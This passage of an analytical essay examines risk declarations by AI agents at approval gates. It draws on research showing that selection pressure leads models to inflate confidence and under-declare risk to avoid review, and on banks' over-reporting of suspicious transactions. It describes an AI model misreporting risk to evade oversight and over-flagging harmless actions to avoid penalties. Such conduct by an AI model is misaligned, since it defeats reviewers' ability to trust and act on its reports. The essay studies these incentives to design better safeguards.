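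*w*<sub>C</sub> *S*(*r*, *p*) + *w*<sub>A</sub> *q*(*r*) *R*.

Here *S* is a strictly proper score, *q*(*r*) is the chance that the gate approves the action, and *R* is the reward for the task. The weights *w*<sub>C</sub> and *w*<sub>A</sub> set how much calibration and autonomy count. A blocked action earns no task reward. In the worked example, *w*<sub>C</sub> is 1 and *w*<sub>A</sub>*R* is the stake *b*.

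The expected score is flat at its peak, where the agent reports honestly, so overstating confidence slightly barely lowers it. If the chance of approval rises in proportion to the overstatement, the sum of the two terms is highest when the agent declares more confidence than it has. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smooth function of the report to a strictly proper score keeps it strictly proper only if that function is constant, which here means that the declaration has no effect on the chance of approval.

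The size of the distortion depends on the gate. For a gradual gate and Brier's score, the agent raises its confidence by about

(*w*<sub>A</sub>*R* / 2*w*<sub>C</sub>) × the slope of *q*.

Suppose the chance of skipping review falls steadily from 100% at a declared risk of zero to 0% at a declared risk of 50%, a slope of 2. With a stake of 0.05, the agent understates the risk by five percentage points, declaring 15%, for example, when the true risk is 20%. A reader who knows the gate and the stake can add the five points back, but this correction doesn't work when a sharp limit leads the agent to declare the same risk for actions whose true risks differ.

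Gradual gates send some safe actions to review and let some dangerous ones run. An operator who knows the stake may do better with a sharp but stricter limit. Suppose the operator wants to review every action with a true risk above 10%, and the stake is 0.0025. The penalty for under-declaring by five points is also 0.0025, so the operator sets the limit at 5%. The agent then declares 5% for true risks between 5% and 10%, and those actions run. For higher risks, the penalty for declaring 5% is larger than the gain, so those actions go to review. The gate handles every action correctly, even though many declarations are false.

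This correction works only while the stake is small, because the limit can't go below zero. The stake can be at most 0.01 points for a tolerance of 10%, and at most 0.0001 for a tolerance of 1%. If acting unreviewed is worth a full point, the Brier score would need a weight of at least 100 for the 10% tolerance and 10,000 for the 1% tolerance. Operators of dangerous tools want low tolerances, so they are the least likely to meet this condition.

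The result covers only Brier's score, whose penalty for declaring zero risk is at most one point. The lopsided proper score in the previous section has no such maximum. With that score and a stake of 0.1, which is ten times too large for Brier's score, limiting declared risk to about 1.6% would allow exactly the actions whose true risk is at most 10%. Both calculations assume that every task has the same stake. If stakes vary, there may be no single limit that treats every action correctly.

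An auditor can look for under-declaration by comparing declared risks with outcomes, but small gaps take a long time to find. Under Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points with error rates of 5%, but a one-point gap takes about 60,000. Extreme claims are easier to refute, since a single harm disproves a declared risk of zero.

### The trilemma and its assumptions

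The trilemma is between helpfulness (choosing the most useful action), calibration (declaring risk accurately) and autonomy (acting without approval). An agent can't fully achieve all three if the most useful action is sometimes riskier than the gate allows. It can ask for permission and give up autonomy, under-declare the risk and give up calibration, or choose a safer action and give up some helpfulness.

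Stated this way, the impossibility is almost true by definition, because the gate stops any honest agent that proposes an action above the limit. The analysis of incentives is more informative because it predicts when an agent will misreport, but it depends on several assumptions that may not hold for a particular agent.

One assumption Lovén and colleagues make in working out the best gate is that the agent does not change its action. They acknowledge that switching to a safer action may serve the agent better than misreporting. For example, an agent that copies a directory before deleting it lowers the true risk and can pass the gate honestly, so the operator wants the gate to encourage this.

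Another assumption is that a blocked action earns nothing and an approved one never earns a negative reward. But in OpenHands, a user can approve a flagged command within seconds, so the agent may lose only a little time. The agent's reward may also fall when it does harm. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, causing harm loses 5, and sending the action to review earns nothing. At a true risk of 20%, acting without review earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 points. Above 20%, the agent does better by sending the action to review.

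In the model, the agent also knows the exact probability of success. Language models often do not, as the overconfidence measured by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju shows, so an operator may see under-declaration that the gate did not cause.

### Selecting responses with 540 settings

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. Instead of training the model, they sampled up to 32 responses per task and selected the one with the highest payoff, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for clearing the gate. They varied the number of responses, the weight of the bonus, the gate's limit and the random seed, for a total of 540 configurations.

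Lovén and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in this experiment from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its response, instead of asking the model to state it. In an earlier version with stated confidence, the model stated 100% in 93% of the selected responses and 95% in the rest, which left too little variation to analyse.

Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 responses cut the average Brier score by 50% compared with using a single response. A bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration made the score 41% worse than no bonus. Confidence on tasks below the gate's limit rose with the weight of the bonus until it equalled the weight of calibration, then levelled off.

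The selected responses also bunched just above the limit. When the limit was 70%, on tasks where the model was right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected responses had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% under either random selection or no selection. The bunching depends on the selection rule. When Lovén and colleagues used a rule that favoured higher confidence among responses that cleared the limit, the bunching reversed at the two lower limits because the selected responses moved toward the top of the confidence range.

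They repeated the whole experiment with two other models, and all five hypotheses held for each. In the table, *d* is the size of a change in standard deviations, and *z* is its distance from no effect in standard errors.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Yi 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with accuracy below 70% | 72 | 61 | 88 |
| Worse Brier score with the bonus (*d*) | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| Inflation rising with the bonus (*z*) | 3.76 | 2.76 | 2.71 |
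| Bunching above the limit (*z*) | 30.2 | 26.4 | 14.9 |

The result for one of the five hypotheses provides little support for the theory. Inflated confidence was concentrated on tasks below the limit, as predicted, but the same pattern appeared when Lovén and colleagues selected responses at random, so it reflects the model's usual overconfidence on hard tasks. They also revised the tests for two hypotheses after finalizing the original versions, and disclosed both changes.

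The remaining results show that the payoff favours inflated confidence when a selector can choose among varied responses, but not that a model would learn to inflate its confidence in training. With a sharp limit, a small departure from honesty lowers the score and gains nothing until the declaration crosses the limit, so a model that starts out honest and varies its declarations only slightly could stay honest. Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes confidence upward for a class of models whose reports vary symmetrically over a wide range, but leave training experiments to future work.

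### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. They have not tested either one.

In the first, *commitment*, the operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent hands any other action, and any action whose true risk is above the limit, to a person or a more capable system. The proof assumes that this delegate performs the task as well as possible and that a verifier blocks any departure from the policy. A verifier can easily check whether an action is on a list. Checking whether the agent honestly reported a 20% risk is much harder, because an auditor needs many outcomes to do so. Lovén and colleagues explicitly assume honest reporting here and do not derive it from the agent's incentives. In practice, commitment is most convincing for the part of the policy that doesn't depend on a declaration.

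The second remedy, *role separation*, assigns the declaration to a second model, a critic. The actor earns reward for tasks, while the critic earns reward only for accurate risk estimates. Since the critic gains nothing when the gate approves an action, it does best by reporting its honest estimate. OpenAI's Codex divides the work similarly, although its reviewer does not state a probability. Khullar and colleagues' experiments also support separation, since models judged actions more accurately when they saw them in a new conversation than when the actions were presented as their own.

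The critic needs the same information as the actor. If the actor has read a file that shows the directory is the only copy, a critic given only the command will underestimate the risk. Small errors also matter more for the gate than for the score. Halving the critic's typical error roughly quarters the loss in Brier score, but only halves the share of actions that the critic puts on the wrong side of the limit. A critic with a very good score may still let through many actions just above the limit.

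### Paying back the stake

The problem of forecasters with a stake in the decision predates AI agents. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park if the chance of rain is low and in a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

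Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, a payment that, added to the forecaster's own benefit from the decision, equals a proper score. At a gate, the operator could credit the agent with the value of acting unreviewed whenever its declaration sends an action to review. If that value is 0.05 points, the agent gets 0.05 points whether or not the action is reviewed, so only the proper score depends on what it declares. Lovén and colleagues' model excludes this option because the designer may choose only a score and a gate. Developers who train an agent usually control its rewards too, so many of them are less restricted than the model assumes.

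Compensation requires an estimate of the stake. Boutilier shows that a limited error in this estimate leads to limited misreporting, which depends most on how sharply the score curves near the points where the decision changes. With Brier's score, if the operator underestimates the stake by 0.0025 points, the agent under-declares only risks within five percentage points of the limit. Compensation also gives the agent less reason to look for a safer way to do the task, because it earns as much for a reviewed action as for a finished one.

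### When the forecast determines which outcome anyone sees

The mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony takes place. But an agent's declaration can determine whether the action happens, and if it doesn't happen, no one observes its outcome. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can give a forecaster a reason to misreport under a proper score, even if the forecaster doesn't care which action the decision maker takes.

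In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company rewards the expert for improving the forecast of the project it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse project, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

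Chen and colleagues credit this insight to Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that a decision maker who always follows a fixed rule can't give an expert a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly. When there are only two outcomes, good and bad, Othman and Sandholm also found scores that lead the expert to identify the best option and forecast it honestly, though the forecasts for the other options may be false.

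An agent that proposes an action and declares its risk is giving both advice and a forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when one expert does both, a score that strictly rewards honesty about anything except the expected value of the recommended action also distorts the recommendation. Under the Brier score, for instance, an expert would recommend an action certain to turn out badly over a better one with an uncertain result, because the bad outcome is easier to predict.

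Their solution is in effect to give or sell the expert shares in the decision maker's project, so that the expert gains when the decision maker does. If the expert can buy shares at a range of prices, the number it buys shows how much it expects the project to be worth. This fits the reward in RLCR, the training method in the previous section, where an answer's value depends only on whether it is right, so its expected value is the same as its probability of success. The two differ for an agent whose actions vary in benefit as well as risk. A risky action with a large benefit can have the same expected value as a safe one with a small benefit, so a score of this kind gives the agent no strict incentive to say which it has proposed.

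### Outcomes hidden by heeded warnings

Lovén and colleagues score every declaration, even for actions that the gate blocks. An operator usually can't do this. If a reviewer rejects a deletion, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, so the operator can't penalize the agent for a false alarm.

A proper score can then work like a one-sided penalty. This happens at the earlier gate, with its 10% limit and Brier's score, if the reviewer rejects every flagged action and the operator scores only actions that run. An honest declaration for an action with a true risk of 1% has an expected penalty of 0.0099. A declaration of 50% has none, because the action never runs and the score's penalty for false alarms is never applied. An agent with no other stake therefore does best by getting every action blocked. Any declaration above 10% achieves this, so the reader can't tell a risk of 11% from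 one of 99%.

But the value of acting without review gives the agent a reason to declare a lower risk. The table shows the highest true risk at which the agent gets its action past the gate, whether or not its declaration is honest.

| Value of acting unreviewed | If the operator scores every declaration | If the operator scores only actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 1% |
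| 0.05 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.09 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 55% | 24% |

In the last column, the two distortions cancel at a stake of 0.09, and the gate stops exactly the actions it should. Deducting 0.09 points for each blocked action would have the same effect for an agent with no stake. But the agent flags safe actions if the task is slightly less valuable, and lets dangerous ones through if it is slightly more valuable.

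A different problem arises when the reviewer makes the action safer instead of blocking it. Suppose a deletion has a true risk of 20%, and a declaration above 10% prompts the reviewer to make a backup, which cuts the risk to 2%. The agent's score then depends on an outcome that its own warning has changed. Honestly declaring 20% carries an expected penalty of 0.052, while declaring 11% still gets the backup and lowers the penalty to 0.028. Declaring 10% would forgo the backup and raise the penalty to 0.17. The agent therefore does best by declaring just enough risk to trigger the review. An auditor may also conclude that an honest agent exaggerates, because harm follows only 2% of its 20% declarations, even though its warnings were accurate and led to the backups that prevented most of the harm.

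### Letting some flagged actions run

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to questions less likely to be picked, students have a reason to work on all of them.

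An operator could apply this at a gate by running a random one in 20 flagged actions unchanged and multiplying their scores by 20. Declaring a 50% risk for an action whose true risk is 1% then has an expected penalty of 0.25, the same as if every flagged action ran. An honest declaration still has an expected penalty of 0.0099, so the agent no longer gains by raising a false alarm.

Letting some flagged actions run causes some avoidable harm. Among the 1,000 actions in the earlier examples, a gate with a limit of 10% flags the 20 deletions, each with a true risk of 30%. Running one in 20 of them means running one deletion, which causes an average of 0.3 harms. That may be acceptable if harm means an hour of repair work, but not if it means losing the only copy of a database or publishing a password.

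Reducing the chance makes such harm rarer but also makes the score less useful. If the operator runs one flagged action in 1,000, this agent gets one score for a flagged action in about 50,000 actions, and that score is weighted by 1,000. If the operator exempts the most dangerous actions, so that it never runs or scores those with a declared risk above 50%, an agent can escape every penalty by declaring 51%. Chen and colleagues also point out that a decision maker's promise to take an action it knows to be bad may not be credible.

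*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that competition can reduce the need for random choice. If two or more agents forecast the same actions and one agent's gain is another's loss, the decision maker can give them a strict incentive to be honest while randomising among only some of the actions. The guarantee covers only actions that have a chance of being chosen, so it excludes any action the operator would never allow.

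### Replays and later judgments

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists three ways around the problem of forecasts that determine their own outcomes: random choice, compensation, and outcomes that don't depend on the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops the third. The forecaster predicts an observable substitute for the consequences of each action and is scored against that substitute. The decision maker can then always take the best action, because the choice no longer affects the score.

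For an AI agent, one substitute is a replay in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. The operator blocks the real deletion, runs it in the copy and checks whether anything breaks. This can work well for file operations, software updates and database changes if the copy is close enough to the original. It works less well for emails and payments, whose harm depends on what other people do, or for failures that occur only under real traffic.

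Experts can judge some of these cases. A specialist could examine a blocked payment a week later, when more is known about the recipient, and decide whether it would have gone to a fraudster. The specialist should not see the agent's declaration before deciding, because it could influence the verdict and make the agent's score again depend partly on its own report.

Either substitute gives the agent a reason to forecast the substitute's result instead of the real harm. If experts judge 30% of a type of action harmful when only 20% would really do harm, the agent's best declaration is 30%. If a sandbox reproduces only half of the harms, the best declaration for a true risk of 20% is 10%, which would pass the gate in the worked example. Before relying on sandbox replays, an operator can test them on actions that also go ahead in reality and compare the results. But most actions that go ahead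 have low declarations, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the dangerous actions for which the operator most needs a substitute.

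## When over-reporting makes reports uninformative

Over-declaration does little harm if the reader can work out what the agent really believes. The fifth premise of the argument against one-sided penalties is that the reader can't do this. The premise holds for an agent that declares every action HIGH, because its declarations are the same whatever it believes. It is less clear whether the premise holds for an agent, or an institution, that over-reports heavily but still leaves some things unreported.

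### How much a flag changes the reader's estimate

A declaration is informative to the extent that it changes the reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. A reader who knows only this gives any one action a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is the *base rate*. An honest but imperfect agent flags 50 actions, 18 of which are dangerous. A flag then raises the reader's estimate from 2% to 36%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2%, since only two of the other 950 actions are dangerous. If the agent flags all 1,000 actions, a flag leaves the estimate at 2%.

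The table adds two intermediate steps. The last column gives the share of the reader's initial uncertainty that the flags remove, calculated as resolution divided by uncertainty in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

| Actions flagged | Dangerous actions among them | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 7% |
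| 500 | 20 | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | none left | 0% |

An agent that flags 500 of its 1,000 actions misses no dangerous ones, so a reviewer can safely skip the other 500. But reviewers rarely have time to check 500 actions. A reviewer who can check only 50 finds 18 dangerous actions when the agent flags honestly. Picking 50 at random from a longer list of flags, the same reviewer finds about five dangerous actions if the agent flags 200, two if it flags 500 and one if it flags all 1,000.

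Knowing that the agent exaggerates doesn't help this reviewer, because it gives no hint about which flags to discount.

### Cheap talk and costly lies

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such messages in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows a fact, such as how risky an action is, and a receiver chooses a response, such as how much care to take. The sender wants a somewhat stronger response than the receiver would choose with the same knowledge. The receiver knows about this bias and allows for it.

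Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender then reveals only a range in which the risk lies. In their standard example, every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the sender wants a response two points higher than the receiver wants, it can credibly distinguish at most five ranges, with boundaries at 4%, 16%, 36% and 64%. With a bias of ten points, it can distinguish only two, divided at 30%. With a bias of 25 points or more, its messages carry no information.

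A sender whose risk is exactly 30%, the boundary, is indifferent between the two messages. It wants the receiver to respond as if the risk were 40%. The lower message produces a response suited to 15%, the middle of the lower range, and the higher message produces one suited to 65%. Both are 25 points from 40%.

The ranges widen toward the top, so a sender that wants to exaggerate is least precise about the largest risks. But if the bias is small, the messages still carry some information, because the sender cares how the receiver responds and gains nothing from a message that the receiver discounts. A one-sided penalty doesn't limit exaggeration this way, because it depends on the declaration rather than the reader's response. An agent can therefore still avoid the penalty by declaring HIGH, even after readers have stopped believing it.

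Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) adds a cost that grows with the distance between the message and the truth. A proper score imposes a cost of this kind. Senders then inflate their messages, but the reader can correct most of them because each low or medium risk has its own message. Inflated messages cannot go past the top of the scale, so the highest risks all get the same message.

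Suppose the sender again wants a response ten points too high, and a lie harms it as much as a response that is wrong by the same amount. It then declares about 7% for a risk of 2%, 23% for a risk of 14% and 60% for a risk of 50%. It declares 100% for every risk above about 86%. If a lie harms it a quarter as much, that threshold falls to about 62%.

Such bunching would matter little for a gate that reviews everything above 10%, since all the bunched actions need review anyway, but it would matter more for a reviewer who has to decide which of them to check first. Both models also assume that the reader knows how biased the sender is, and the operator of a newly trained agent may not know this.

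### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

Banks that report suspected money laundering face incentives much like those of an agent under a one-sided penalty. In the United States, they send *suspicious activity reports* (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with law enforcement. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report laundering but not for filing a needless report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this imbalance can leave the authorities with less information.

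To illustrate the model, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers and 100 of them are money laundering, a far higher share than in reality.

1. The bank decides whether to monitor its transfers, at $100 each. Monitoring gives a high or low signal that is right 90% of the time. Of the 180 transfers with a high signal, 90 are laundering. Of the 820 with a low signal, ten are.
2. The bank decides which transfers to report, also at $100 each. A report can express only that a transfer is suspicious, not how suspicious.
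3. The authority sees which transfers the bank reported and decides how hard to investigate each group. Suppose its costs are such that its best effort uncovers laundering with a probability equal to the share of laundering in the group. It then uncovers 50% of the laundering among reported transfers and 1.2% among unreported ones.
4. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine.

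A transfer with a low signal has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the authority would uncover the laundering 1.2% of the time. The chance of a fine for not reporting the transfer is therefore about 0.015%. Staying silent is cheaper than filing a $100 report as long as the fine is below about $672,000, and above that the bank reports every transfer.

The fine can also be too small. At this level of investigation, monitoring pays for itself only if the fine is at least about $108,000. When the fine is between the two figures, the bank monitors transfers and reports only those with a high signal, and the authority uncovers about 45 of the 100 cases of laundering.

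If the fine is above $672,000, the reports no longer distinguish one transfer from another. The authority receives 1,000 reports, each with a 10% chance of involving laundering, and its best effort uncovers ten cases, as many as if the bank had reported nothing. Society is worse off than without reports, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this rise and fall of prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases.

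The bank's incentive to report depends on the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority investigates an unreported transfer. If laundering becomes more harmful, the authority investigates harder, which already strengthens that incentive. The fine should then fall, although legislators would instinctively raise it. An operator who starts auditing more of an agent's LOW declarations would have the same reason to reduce the penalty for each miss.

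Selective reporting also requires reports to be expensive enough compared with monitoring. If a report cost $10 instead of $100, the bank would need a fine of at least $93,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, but it would report everything once the fine passed $67,000, so no fine would produce selective reports. AI agents have this problem because writing HIGH takes almost no effort. Under the model's assumptions, if assessing risk takes an agent any effort, a miss penalty alone can't induce it both to make that effort and to flag selectively. Making the agent wait at the gate when it writes HIGH can give it a reason not to flag everything.

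### Takáts's evidence and remedies

The American record up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed at around 8% of US economic output. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

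These are national totals over a few years, and other causes could explain them. For example, prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution figures also include only cases where laundering was the most serious charge, so they miss reports that helped convict someone of drug trafficking or fraud.

Takáts proposes three remedies:

- **Lower fines.** These help if the fine is above the upper limit and reports cost enough for a workable range to exist.
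- **A safe harbour.** Supervisors would promise a bank with a good reporting record that it won't be fined for some period.
- **A fee for each report.** In the example with $10 reports, a $90 fee would restore the wide range of workable fines. The authority could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason to report less without banks in general paying more.

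### Inspections of Italian banks

Italian data allow a closer test because the authority there rates the quality of each report. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. It compares each inspected bank with similar uninspected banks, before and after the inspection.

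Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports. Reports that the authority rated as high-risk and those it rated as low-risk both increased, and the high-risk share didn't change significantly. If banks had merely been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been poor ones. The increase came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine. Inspections without consequences had no clear effect.

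This doesn't refute the model, in which more pressure improves reports until the fine passes the upper limit. The fines Italian banks faced may have been below that limit. Gara and colleagues also treated all disciplinary actions alike, so their results can't show what very large fines would do.

Their data also include risk ratings from 1 to 5, which are even closer to an agent's risk declaration. An Italian bank rates each report it files, and the authority later gives its own rating. Banks rated about 65% of their reports as high-risk (3 or above), while the authority rated only 50% that way. After an inspection, the share that banks rated as high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, without a significant rise in the authority's ratings. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look diligent.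 Either way, the gap between the two ratings suggests that pressure can inflate declared risk even when it doesn't reduce the average quality of reports.

### Italy's change to risk-based rules

In 2009, Italy introduced a *risk-based* system for reporting money laundering, in which banks rely more on their own judgement and less on fixed criteria. The system was meant to reduce useless reports, but in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues conclude that banks began to report on weaker evidence. The authority dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 21% in 2009 and 13% in 2010.

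The dismissal rate then dropped to 4% in 2011 and 5% in 2012, even though banks kept filing more reports. The paper attributes the drop to the authority's new computer system. A backlog may explain part of the 2011 figure, since the authority had not analysed 37% of that year's reports. But in 2012 the backlog was back to its 2008 level and the dismissal rate was still low. If the new system caused the drop, better processing made up for some of the banks' over-reporting, which counts against the fifth premise.

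The evidence that banks lowered their standard for reporting is weaker than it looks. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer how much evidence banks required from the number of reports relative to crimes that produce money to launder, so their estimate falls automatically when reports grow faster than crime. They also infer from their model, without direct data, that banks missed fewer cases. Finally, they claim that the standard was close to the one that best deters laundering. For that to be true, there must be less laundering where banks demanded more evidence, but the coefficients in their regression table have the opposite sign.

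### Fewer reports in the Netherlands, then many more

The Netherlands is the best-known case in which risk-based rules seemed to work. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that the number of Dutch reports, excluding those on money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. That year, the Dutch authority judged 48% of the banks' reports to be suspicious.

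Low fines are one possible explanation. The maximum Dutch fine for not reporting was €150,000, and courts and prosecutors rarely imposed one. In the United States, several banks had paid $24 million or more. Unger and van Waarden also credit a legal culture of advice and cooperation, and doubt that a country with a harsher tradition could simply copy the fines.

However, the number of reports declined only if money transfers are excluded. With transfers included, the total rose to 214,040 in 2007, partly because two large transfer companies had come under the reporting duty. The Netherlands had also raised one of the thresholds for reports from banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would reduce the number of reports even if incentives stayed the same. The 48% has no earlier figure to compare it with, so the claim that quality improved rests mainly on the convictions.

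The Dutch authority could also sort the reports by combining them with police files, tax records, company registers and bank account data. Someone with a very low income who buys expensive jewellery then stands out, even if the seller's report conveys little suspicion. Readers with this much information of their own can learn a good deal from diluted reports, but Unger and van Waarden think many other countries would reject the loss of privacy.

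A later Dutch rule required institutions to report transactions solely because they involved countries on an EU blacklist. According to Couvée, in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations*, the rule produced roughly 358,000 filings in a year, and fewer than 1% of them contained potential evidence of crime. The authority could not analyse them all. Institutions filed these reports because of a fixed rule, not a fear of fines. An agent could over-report in a similar way by following a policy that marks every deletion as HIGH.

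The number of reports from Dutch banks has since grown from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026). The banks' compliance costs reached about €1.6 billion in 2024. The auditors found that report quality varied between banks, that the authority did not check it, and that nobody could tell whether the extra checks helped detect laundering. Dutch reporting is therefore no longer a clear success, though the auditors' figures don't prove that the average report has become worse.

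### American reports today

The number of SARs filed each year in the United States has kept rising, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), compared with 649,000 in 2007. FinCEN's penalties for violations of all kinds totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

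FinCEN's review doesn't give the share of SARs that investigators found useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in 2022 that law enforcement agencies "largely do not collect such data" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog*, 2022).

The available figures mostly measure how many investigations involve a report. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one bank report of any kind on the main subject. This is a poor test of over-reporting, because the figure would be 100% if banks reported every customer. The 11.7% of investigations that began with such a report, usually a SAR, are better evidence that the reports are useful.

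Judging dilution requires knowing what share of reports contribute to an investigation. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs that named subjects of five FBI programmes in 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. This is only a lower bound, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may be useful without naming a current suspect. In a user survey, 91% of respondents who search the data called it valuable, but they were rating the database as a whole, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what can be concluded from the survey.

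Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they are suspicious. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of these reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to a GAO study described in regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). This percentage can't substitute for the missing SAR figure, because banks don't use judgement when deciding whether to file these reports.

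US regulators have begun to discourage low-value SARs. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to common questions about when to file. Banks don't have to document a decision not to file (NCUA, 2025). According to a summary by KPMG, a series of cash transactions just under $10,000 requires a SAR only if the bank has reason to suspect an attempt to avoid the report required for larger cash transactions. FinCEN's (2025) announcement quoted a Treasury official's aim to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

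The answer about documentation matters most for incentives. A bank that writes a justification each time it decides not to report may find it easier to file, so removing this requirement makes selective reporting less work. But the answers include neither of two remedies from Takáts, a lower fine for missed cases and a charge for needless reports. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that in its annual review, published in April 2026, FinCEN credited its deregulatory efforts with $10 billion in savings. Savings in compliance costs don't show whether the remaining reports have become more informative.

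### How banks differ from AI agents

Over-reporting by banks makes reports less informative partly because each report can convey so little. In Takáts's model, a bank can't indicate how suspicious it is. An AI agent can state a probability with almost no extra effort, unless its designers limit it to a few levels.

The model also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. A clerk's impression of a customer is gone by the time a case reaches court, but an operator can save everything an agent read before it declared a risk, then give the same material to another model or run the agent on it again. This can expose an agent that declares HIGH for what every other assessor considers a harmless directory listing, though it doesn't reveal the agent's belief with certainty.

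Banks report on their customers, while agents report on their own actions. A HIGH declaration can stop an agent from working. A bank may lose a customer's business by reporting, but it can normally keep working. An agent can also sometimes make its action safer, whereas a bank can't make a laundered transfer legitimate.

Each bank's needless reports also make every other bank's reports harder to find, and the bank that files them suffers little of the harm. By contrast, a company that runs its own agents usually sets the penalties, pays the reviewers and suffers the harm from a missed warning, so it has a direct interest in correcting a bad penalty and can do so without waiting for a legislature. This is less true of a developer that trains an agent for thousands of customers, because the customers' reviewers have to read the extra warnings.

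## How people respond to repeated false alarms

Under pooling, even an attentive reviewer learns nothing from a HIGH declaration. An informative HIGH can also have no effect if the reviewer has stopped reading after approving a long run of harmless actions. In the earlier example, an honest agent flagged 50 actions, 18 of them dangerous, but a reviewer who approves all 50 gets no benefit from the flags. A gate such as OpenHands' confirmation rule can require the reviewer to click, but it can't ensure that they read the action first.

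Ignoring a useless warning looks the same as ignoring a useful one, so a high rate of ignored warnings is weak evidence of inattention. A better test is whether people respond more often to the warnings that matter.

### Overstated rain forecasts

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts by an American broadcaster with the rainfall at 42 locations over 14 months. The average chance of rain in same-day forecasts was 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. When the forecast was 20%, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate.

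Bickel and Kim point to the forecasters' software as the cause, although this looks like the effect of a lopsided penalty, since viewers presumably mind unexpected rain more than an unused umbrella. Forecasters only changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry.

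The forecasts were still informative. The same-day forecasts had a squared error 36% lower than if they had always given the average frequency of rain, and a viewer who kept records could have learned that a forecast of 20% meant about a 5% chance of rain. Bickel and Kim did not study viewers, so their data can't show whether anyone made this correction or just paid less attention.

### Tornado warnings

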